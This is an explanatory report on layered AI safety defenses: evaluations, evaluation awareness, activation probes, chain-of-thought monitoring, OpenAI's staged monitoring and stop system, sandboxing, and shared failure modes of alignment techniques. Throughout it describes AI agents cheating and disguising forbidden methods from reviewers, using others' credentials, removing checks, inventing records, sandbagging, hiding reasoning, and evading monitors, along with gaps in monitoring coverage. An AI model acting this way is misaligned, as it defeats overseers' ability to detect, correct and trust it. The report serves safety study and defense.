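The agents' best method beat the best human one on the seven failures for which human researchers proposed methods, but the comparison favored the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150 attempts.

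Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65 percent on the auditor's measure of alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The training needed only about 2,400 examples. But the auditor's score was also the training target in this experiment, so it is weaker evidence of general improvement than the hidden test in the main study.

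The study did not test the harder cases. It covered only failures that a fixed test can score, which excludes much of alignment research, and agents can't optimize against a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Each attempt was short, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

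Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), worry most about the excluded work. They argue that even an AI that does not intend to sabotage its research can produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. There is some evidence that AI systems are poor judges of such work. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic tested how well a model could judge proposals for AI safety research, and the model agreed with experienced researchers in 60 percent of cases.

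Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. No cheating was detected in the methods reported as the best. But the reviewer, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have missed the same things they did.

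### Evaluations as a layer

Capability evaluations measure whether a model can do something if it tries, such as break into a computer network. Developers use them to decide how strong the other safeguards need to be. Evaluations of tendencies measure what a model does when it has a choice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several that the company runs on its GPT-6.2 models, including tests of whether an agent ignores an explicit refusal of permission, hides obstacles from the user or carries out unauthorized requests from other agents.

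Both kinds usually consist of fixed tasks, which make it easy to compare one model with the next but cover only failures that someone has already thought of. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or AI systems search for new failures. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to vary a task, observe how the model responds and try again. These auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records to replace missing ones without telling the user.

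The design of a test determines which failures it can reveal. Kumari reports Anthropic's example of a user who asks several questions about finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems harmless, but together they amount to preparation for a romance scam. A test that scores each answer separately would miss this. A test that counts refusals could give a perfect score to a model that refuses to talk to anyone who mentions suicide, including people who need help. Anthropic also found that an AI judge may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning.

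An evaluation, like a monitor's alert, prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Developers can retrain the model, restrict its use or decide not to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a September 2026 Reuters report.

Even a developer who always acts on bad test results will miss failures that no test covers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, behaved in unwanted ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, retrained the model and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

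Reusing tests in this way also makes the two layers less independent. Once developers train a model until it passes a test, passing is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. The hidden test in the study by Chen and colleagues partly solved this problem, because the agents could not optimize for it.

### Recognizing a test

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognizes that it is probably being tested. In a 2025 study described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Needham and colleagues asked nine models to tell which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also suspected tests too often.

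*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured three things. For the first, the researchers asked a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify a complete transcript as a test or real use. For the other two, they searched the original model's chain of thought for remarks about being in an alignment test and for metagaming. The table shows some of the results, including those for simulated use, a new kind of evaluation built from real conversations.

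| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning includes metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

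These figures suggest that a standard test might reveal very little about a model that hides its misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaved only when this classifier would label the conversation as real use. It would misbehave in about one scheming test in 10,000, but could do so in about 95 percent of real conversations. Williams and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-5.2 does this, and a model in the middle of a task has less information than a classifier reading the full transcript. But the clues that a conversation was a test were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

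How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. GPT-5.2 could recognize nearly every scheming test when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of them. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found such remarks in 43 percent of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and in 16 percent from the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The later model may have recognized the tests less often, or it may have mentioned them less often when it did.

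Evaluation awareness can arise without any training on alignment tests. During o3's capability training, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about how a task will be graded helps a model get high rewards in general. If so, more capability training may produce more evaluation awareness. In a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

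A model that recognizes a capability test could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible, and that Anthropic's models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. Sandbagging would be especially harmful to layered defenses, because developers who underestimate a model's abilities may also give it weaker monitoring and containment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second International AI Safety Report that reliable testing before release has become harder.

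### Behavior in tests and in real use

In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found that six models all respected warnings less often in a test than in comparable real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). For this one kind of behavior, the result is the opposite of the obvious fear that a model will behave better in tests than in real use.

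The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models often misunderstood what the test was for. Models respected the warnings 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they guessed that the warnings were malicious instructions to resist.

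The study covers six models and one kind of behavior, and the test cases only roughly match the real ones. But it shows that awareness of being tested can distort a result in either direction, so developers can't correct for it by assuming that real behavior is always somewhat worse. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test could help developers choose between two models even though it gave the wrong rate for both.

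Building evaluations from real use can narrow the gap. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. These conversations looked about as much like tests as real ones did (see the table above), so a model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test would probably misbehave in them too.

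The method also predicted changes in behavior better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For the kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. In a retrospective test, it revealed a failure that OpenAI had not known to look for before releasing GPT-5.1. The model had been using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

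The method's largest error came later, in predicting the same failure. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would fail this way in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system.

Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use outside services, and letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate these systems' responses. When that model had access to the original code and records of past responses, a GPT-5.4 judge could hardly distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. OpenAI expects later models to get better at detecting the remaining inconsistencies, so developers will have to keep improving the simulation.

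Even a perfect simulation is likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including one.

### What passes through both layers

Safety training is good at reducing common failures that raters can recognize and that occur in situations similar to the training examples. Sycophancy and compliance with known jailbreaks are typical cases. Evaluations are good at finding failures that testers have thought of and that occur often enough to show up in a sample. They can also reveal damage done by training if they include the kind of work where the damage appears.

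Safety training and evaluations are both likely to miss a failure that nobody has imagined, because developers have neither training examples nor a test for it. Adversarial testing sometimes finds such a failure by searching. An output with a flaw too subtle for experts to recognize gets a high rating in training and passes the evaluation. If developers train and test on short exercises, both layers are also likely to miss failures that appear only after days of work on real systems.

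A deceptively aligned model could also get through both safety training and evaluations, and more tests of the kind it already recognizes would not help. Developers would need evaluations that the model could not distinguish from real use, or evidence that does not depend on its behavior.

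## What do interpretability and deployment safeguards add?

Interpretability examines the computation that produces a model's behavior, so it can provide evidence that does not depend on the behavior itself. Deployment safeguards are measures around a running model, such as monitoring, isolation, access limits and human response. They can limit the harm a misaligned model does even if nobody knows it is misaligned.

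### How a probe works

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations. Many features of the text, such as its language or topic, leave recognizable patterns in these numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognize one such pattern. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

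Here the *a*'s are the activations, and the *w*'s and *b* are numbers set during training. To train a probe for deception, researchers collect examples in which the model is deceptive and examples in which it is honest. They record the activations for both, then adjust the *w*'s and *b*, without changing the model, until the deceptive examples get higher scores. The trained probe flags any text whose score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more deception but raises more false alarms.

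Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. OpenAI can therefore run them on every token (a word or part of a word) that a monitored model produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A probe may also detect something the model never writes down. A deceptively aligned model can give the same answers as an honest one, but its activations might differ if it arrives at those answers by working out how to stay in use.

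The hard part of training a probe to detect deception is getting reliable labels. A false statement is deceptive only if the model has the information that it is false, so researchers can't label it from the output alone. They can instruct the model to lie, but the probe may then learn to detect that the model is following an instruction to lie. The activations of a model that deceives people for its own purposes might be different, and researchers have no labeled examples of deception that nobody has noticed.

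More generally, training rewards any pattern that separates the two sets of examples. If most of the deceptive examples involve money, the probe may partly learn to detect talk about money. It would then do well on test examples collected in the same way but badly on deception about other subjects. Google DeepMind found a related weakness in probes for detecting misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing kinds of probe had difficulty generalizing from short inputs to long ones, and it introduces new kinds designed to address this.

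### One useful layer, but no guarantee

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers should not expect to certify a model as safe using interpretability. Current tools give an incomplete and partly inaccurate picture of a model's computation, so researchers may search for deception and miss it. Nanda also thought behavioral testing was not reliable enough, since a capable model might recognize the test. He still thought interpretability was worth including in a larger set of safeguards, because an imperfect method can catch some failures that the others miss.

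OpenAI's use of probes in 2026 fits this view. The company uses them to decide what to examine more closely, and in October it was still checking whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Its research also suggests that one probe may be too few. OpenAI's *Research and releases* summarizes a study that found metagaming seems to involve several overlapping processes, so a probe trained on one of them could miss the others.

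This evidence shows that developers now consider probes useful enough to run on a large scale, but not that a probe can find a deceptively aligned model. Outside researchers are also getting more access to models' internals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze OpenAI's models during training and publish its findings.

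### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is easier to interpret than its activations because it is mostly in ordinary language. An agent that plans to cheat on a programming task might write that the tests check only one file, so it can fill in the expected answer. A monitor that checked only the finished file might miss the cheating.

A model's chain of thought is most informative when a task is too hard to complete without writing down intermediate steps, because some of those steps may reveal what the model is trying to do. If the task is easy, the model can act without writing anything revealing. Developers also have to avoid rewarding the model for reasoning that merely looks good. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders during training.

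OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The Stack reports that the model's system card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

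*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which describes two kinds of monitorability tests. In the standard tests, researchers left the signals that the model gives to monitors unchanged. In the adversarial tests, they tried to get the model to avoid detection. Astra showed the decrease in monitorability in the standard tests, and it sometimes went undetected in the adversarial ones, including when it deliberately underperformed. The adversarial results show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI stresses that in its alignment tests Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

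Astra was also better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, scoring 60.9 percent to Sol's 16.1 percent, according to Forkast. A model with more control could follow a legitimate request to reason in a certain format, but it could also leave out whatever a monitor looks for. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It therefore suggests the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since on harder tasks the model would still have to write its steps down.

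The decrease also makes some good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, as other tests suggest. But if the flagging system relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that revealed less in its reasoning would also have received fewer flags.

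Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which let a model run its internal state through the same part of the network several times before it writes the next token. The model can therefore do more work between written words, where only interpretability could reveal it. The safety experts Fortune describes feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque, though they did not necessarily blame the architecture for making Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds for the industry. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the criteria for passing the first threshold would focus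 on whether models can still be monitored.

### OpenAI's monitoring system, stage by stage

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that combines probes, chain-of-thought monitoring and other evidence. The system has four parts, which OpenAI calls layers and numbers from 0 to 3. "Stages" is a better word here because the parts mostly work in sequence.

At stage 0, probes check the model's activations for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms. Flagged activity goes on to stage 1, as does a random 5 percent of the rest. NDTV Profit reports that all activity from frontier reinforcement learning runs (training in which the most capable models are rewarded for completing tasks) and all internal Codex traffic go straight to stage 1 because of the sensitivity of the probes.

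At stage 1, an AI model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the reviewer has the context that the agent had when it acted. For traffic that skips stage 0, the review happens at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI plans to start checking this traffic at least every 30 minutes.

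If the reviewer finds something suspicious, a second AI agent investigates at stage 2. It can read the monitored agent's full history, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that may need intervention, such as unauthorized access to a system, while alignment investigators look for behavior that deserves research even if it poses no immediate danger.

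Stage 3 applies to sensitive work, including training runs, evaluations and internal use of Codex. An automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other system records and information about previous incidents, then decides whether to alert a person. For other work, the security investigator at stage 2 can alert people directly.

The logs add information that does not depend on what the agent writes. An agent might report that it only read a file, while the network log shows that it also sent the file to another server. This comparison is only as trustworthy as the records. OpenAI's guidelines from September recommend keeping agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them afterwards.

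### Redundancy and screening within the system

Most of the system screens cases in sequence, so if one stage wrongly dismisses a harmful action, the later stages usually don't examine it. The network logs might contain clear evidence of the action, but stage 3 examines a case only if the earlier stages have passed it on. The later stages therefore do more to sort real incidents from false alarms than to catch what the earlier stages missed.

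The random sample is a partial exception, since it gives the reviewer a chance to catch what the probes missed. It adds little protection against any single action. If the probes catch 90 percent of harmful actions, sampling 5 percent of the rest raises the share that reaches the reviewer to only 90.5 percent. The sample is much more useful for discovering a type of behavior that the probes never flag. If the behavior occurs 14 times and OpenAI samples each case independently, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is about 51 percent. After 100 occurrences, it is 99.4 percent. The reviewer still has to recognize the behavior, and if the first occurrence does severe harm, there is only a 5 percent chance that it reaches the reviewer.

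The probes can't wrongly clear traffic that skips them, but the reviewer, which needs more computing power, then has to examine all of it. The probes also don't provide a second check on this traffic.

The two kinds of investigator provide little redundancy because they have different purposes and both depend on the reviewer to send them cases. The monitoring system and isolation are more clearly redundant, since each can still work when the other fails.

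OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but according to Diario TI, the company did not publish detection rates. OpenAI reported that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, though some of that advantage came from instructions it had optimized for Sol. OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reported that the new system would have raised an early alert. Without detection rates, nobody outside the company can estimate how much harm the whole sequence of safeguards would let through.

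### What monitoring costs

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The increase varied between kinds of training and evaluation. The estimate predates the October description, so it may not apply to the later system.

This is part of what researchers call the safety tax, the money, speed or performance given up to make a system safe. In addition to screening, OpenAI saves time by running the monitor in parallel with the work, so training doesn't have to wait for each investigation to finish. But an agent may then complete a harmful action before anyone reviews it.

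Isolation can slow research. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards across all stages of training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security reports that meeting the stricter standards took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research, and that many training and evaluation jobs remained paused while OpenAI moved them to safer environments.

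### From an alert to a stop

High-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Those teams can check the evidence, examine the affected systems and stop the work. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, they are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, and by October OpenAI was building a safeguard that would pause it whenever nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

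False alarms limit how well this works. Diario TI reports that only alerts about frontier training can reach someone at any hour. Most other alerts reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off such notifications for internal Codex traffic. The automatic pause matters most when nobody is available to respond to an alert.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system OpenAI uses to stop a research job once a person or another system has decided to stop it. Each job has an identification number, which the servers that run the model check before they produce more output. Control Room marks the number as terminated, and within 35 seconds the servers refuse further requests from that job. The delay comes from caching, which helps the servers handle the large number of checks. OpenAI put the control in the servers because the code that runs the models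 is more uniform than research code, which changes often and is written by many people.

Control Room also fails closed, so if it becomes unavailable, the servers deny every request. An outage therefore interrupts work but doesn't let requests through unchecked.

The 35 seconds cover only the last step, after Control Room receives an instruction. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes and the decision to pause another 30. Stopping the model also does not undo what it has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research job may keep running without new output from the model, so a program that an agent had already started might continue. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not disclosed independent tests of Control Room or how often it has used it.

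### Four layers and three stages of development

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) groups the company's protections into four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Sandboxing runs the model in an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. A blocking safeguard stops a particular action, such as sending a confidential file outside the company, before it takes effect.

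During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how well aligned the model is. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what each model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. These barriers add redundancy within a single layer, as long as getting through one doesn't also open the others. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out, to find weaknesses.

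Even strict isolation has a gap, because useful work has to leave the sandbox. An isolated model can still write a program with a hidden security flaw that does harm when people use the program elsewhere.

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During internal use, OpenAI's employees can give it wider access to the internet and to the company's code, infrastructure and Slack. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the same post, reports that OpenAI relies more at that stage on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, and focuses on preventing the model from bypassing security restrictions or sending sensitive data to unauthorized destinations. After release, the company has less control over where people use the model and what they connect it to.

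| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | More of the internet, company code, infrastructure and messages | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| Release | Tools and systems that users choose to connect | Alignment and system-level controls, with an adapted form of monitoring |

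OpenAI monitors released models differently from those it uses internally, for technical and privacy reasons. It does not routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The person who has to respond may therefore be a user with no training in judging an AI agent's behavior. The monitor may also have less context, because OpenAI has promised some customers not to keep their data.

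Isolation depends less on the model's good behavior than any other layer does, but developers have to relax it to make the model useful. Protection then rests more on alignment, as well as on monitoring. Much of the evidence for alignment comes from evaluations that a model might recognize, and monitoring became harder with Astra. OpenAI does not claim to have solved this problem. It describes alignment as the main way to prevent misaligned behavior and monitoring as an additional layer, and it says the Astra results show the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

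One layer of defense can also make another harder to evaluate. OpenAI points out that blocking safeguards limit what the company can learn about how a model would act without them. If a safeguard blocks an agent's first attempt, developers never see what the agent would have done next. A long record without harm may therefore be due more to the safeguards than to the model's own behavior, so it would be a poor reason to remove the safeguards.

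### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The first of the two lines of defense in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan corresponds to alignment in OpenAI's layers, and the second to sandboxing and monitoring. The plan treats the model as a possible adversary, so monitors have to work even when the model is trying to avoid them. OpenAI's adversarial tests of Astra apply a similar standard.

Anthropic's published safeguards focus more on misuse by people. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced classifiers that check conversations in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that also uses probes on the model's activations. In this version, classifiers that need little compute screen all the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The arrangement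 resembles the first two stages of OpenAI's system, but looks for dangerous requests and answers rather than for an agent acting against its developers.

The security measures Anthropic introduced in 2025 include a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Because the weights are very large, copying them out would take a long time, which gives the security team a better chance to notice. Anthropic intended the limit mainly as protection against thieves, but it would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself.

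## Which conditions would make several layers fail at once?

Several layers can fail together if they all depend on the same thing, such as a reviewer's ability to recognize bad work. Dung and Mai looked for such dependencies among techniques that shape how an AI system behaves. They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, and judged whether each failure mode applies to each technique.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

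The seven techniques are:

- RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people would rate highly.
- RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which an AI model supplies some or all of the ratings, as in constitutional AI.
- Weak-to-strong training, which trains a strong model on the imperfect answers of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the strong model will outperform the supervisor.
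- Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
- Representation engineering, which finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but would not pursue goals in the world.
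- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and training then teaches those systems to do by themselves what they and the person achieved together.

The failure modes are conditions that could undermine many different techniques:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
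- Models develop a strong tendency toward deceptive alignment early in training.
- AI systems collude, for example when a model and the AI that rates it cooperate against the developers.
- Something in training produces emergent misalignment, by accident or on purpose.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways, for example by behaving well only in situations like those in training.

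RLHF has five of these failure modes. People can't accurately rate work far beyond their own abilities, so RLHF is vulnerable both to extreme capabilities and to tasks that are hard to judge. A deceptively aligned model could pretend to be aligned during training. Researchers have induced emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF, and a model trained this way may behave well only in familiar situations. RLHF avoids two other failure modes, because developers readily pay for a technique that makes their products more useful, and AI systems can't collude when people provide the ratings.

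RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same five failure modes. Both can also fail through collusion, because they involve a second AI system. Sudden jumps in capability are a particular problem for them because, if one generation of models supervises the next, a supervisor that has fallen too far behind may give poor feedback.

Debate depends on a human judge, but Dung and Mai suggest that people might be no more able to follow a debate between superintelligent systems than gorillas are to follow one between humans. The debaters might also collude. However, mathematical results show that honest strategies can win under idealized conditions, so a successful debate could expose a deceptively aligned system. The cost of debate was unclear because nobody had built it into a leading general-purpose model.

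Representation engineering takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to judge the model's work. It might also counter emergent misalignment by targeting the activations associated with it. However, a model that became deceptively aligned early enough might evade it, and training on internal representations might make the model better at deceiving.

A Scientist AI would have no goals that would give it a reason to deceive people. Its main weakness is that it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers would have a strong incentive to use something else. Iterated amplification takes a lot of human work because a person has to break down every task, but that person largely controls which skills the system learns.

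In the table, "yes" means that the condition is a failure mode of the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capabilities | Deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
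| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Which combinations share weaknesses

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven failure modes, so any one of those five could defeat all three. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a common starting point. All three techniques take a model that has already learned most of its abilities from text and adjust its behavior with feedback. Adding them to current training methods also takes fewer resources than adding any other technique on the list.

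The only failure mode that debate and representation engineering share is dangerous generalization. Both would still fail if collusion, which defeats debate, occurred alongside deceptive alignment, which defeats representation engineering. The two may well occur together, since models that hide their aims could have a reason to help each other.

Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair of techniques with no shared or possibly shared failure mode. But Scientist AI's failure mode is that developers choose not to build it, which would leave representation engineering to work alone.

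These results depend on Dung and Mai's judgments. They did not measure how often any technique fails, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so it could mean a 2 percent chance or a 90 percent chance. Two techniques that share a failure mode might often work despite it, and the number of "yes" entries in a technique's row does not measure the risk of using it.

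The table also differs from the text in places. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, which would give it four failure modes instead of the two in the table. They call extreme capabilities a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has "unclear". They later imply that representation engineering is not prone to dangerous generalization, which contradicts both the table and their earlier reasoning. Their July 2026 published version has the same table and discrepancies as their 2025 preprint.

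The analysis leaves out evaluations and monitoring. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they work differently from the seven techniques. But several conditions in the table could also make evaluations, interpretability or deployment safeguards fail.

### Deceptive alignment

Post-training and most evaluations judge a model by its behavior, so a deceptively aligned model can get through both by behaving well. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them misbehave only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The backdoor could remain even after a combination of RLHF, training on examples of good behavior, and training against hostile inputs. The result is evidence that several training methods can fail to remove the same hidden behavior, but not that such behavior arises by itself, because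 the researchers had planted the backdoor.

Interpretability is more likely to keep working, but it still has to detect the kind of deception involved. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a single probe does not detect every type.

A monitor that reads the chain of thought might also work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks where a model has to write out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to. A deceptively aligned model might lose the tendency, but on a hard enough task it would still have to write down some of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself to another server, probably require written reasoning. They caution that the written part could still look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

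How well this layer works therefore depends partly on how well models can control what they write. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents their lack of control as reassuring. This finding is less reassuring for GPT-6 Astra, which controls its chain of thought much better than its predecessor.

Isolation is the layer most likely to keep working when the others fail, if the barrier has no flaw the model can exploit. But developers relax it once they trust a model, and a deceptively aligned model would try to earn that trust.

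### Dangerous generalization

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from training without hiding anything. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so running to the right earned the same reward as looking for the coin, and the agent learned to run to the right instead.

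An evaluation with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the problem either. Similarly, a language model might learn to be honest in general, or only in short conversations with people. Testing it in short conversations can't show which it learned, much as the chat tests in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues missed misbehavior that appeared when the model worked as an agent.

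Probes and AI monitors can fail for the same reason as the model they watch, because they also have to generalize from their training examples. In an unfamiliar situation, such as a new kind of work, the model's good behavior may not carry over, and the probes and monitors may also fail to recognize its misbehavior.

Some layers work better here than against deceptive alignment. A model that has merely learned the wrong rule has no reason to conceal it, so its chain of thought may show what it is doing. An evaluation that changes the conditions can expose the rule, as moving the coin would have done. Isolation and the ability to stop a model also work regardless of why the model misbehaves, though someone has to notice the problem before stopping it.

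### Work that no overseer can judge

RLHF, RLAIF, debate and most evaluations need a judge that can tell good work from bad. Human reviewers and AI monitors have to make the same judgment when they examine a model's output. All of these layers fail at once when the work has a flaw that none of the judges can recognize.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured a simple version of this problem. They used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Adding judges with the same knowledge gaps would not have corrected either mistake.

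Safeguards that don't depend on the quality of the work may survive. Representation engineering examines a model's activations instead of its output, and network logs are useful even if no one understands the program an agent wrote. Isolation can contain a flawed program only until people install it elsewhere.

### Shared model ancestry

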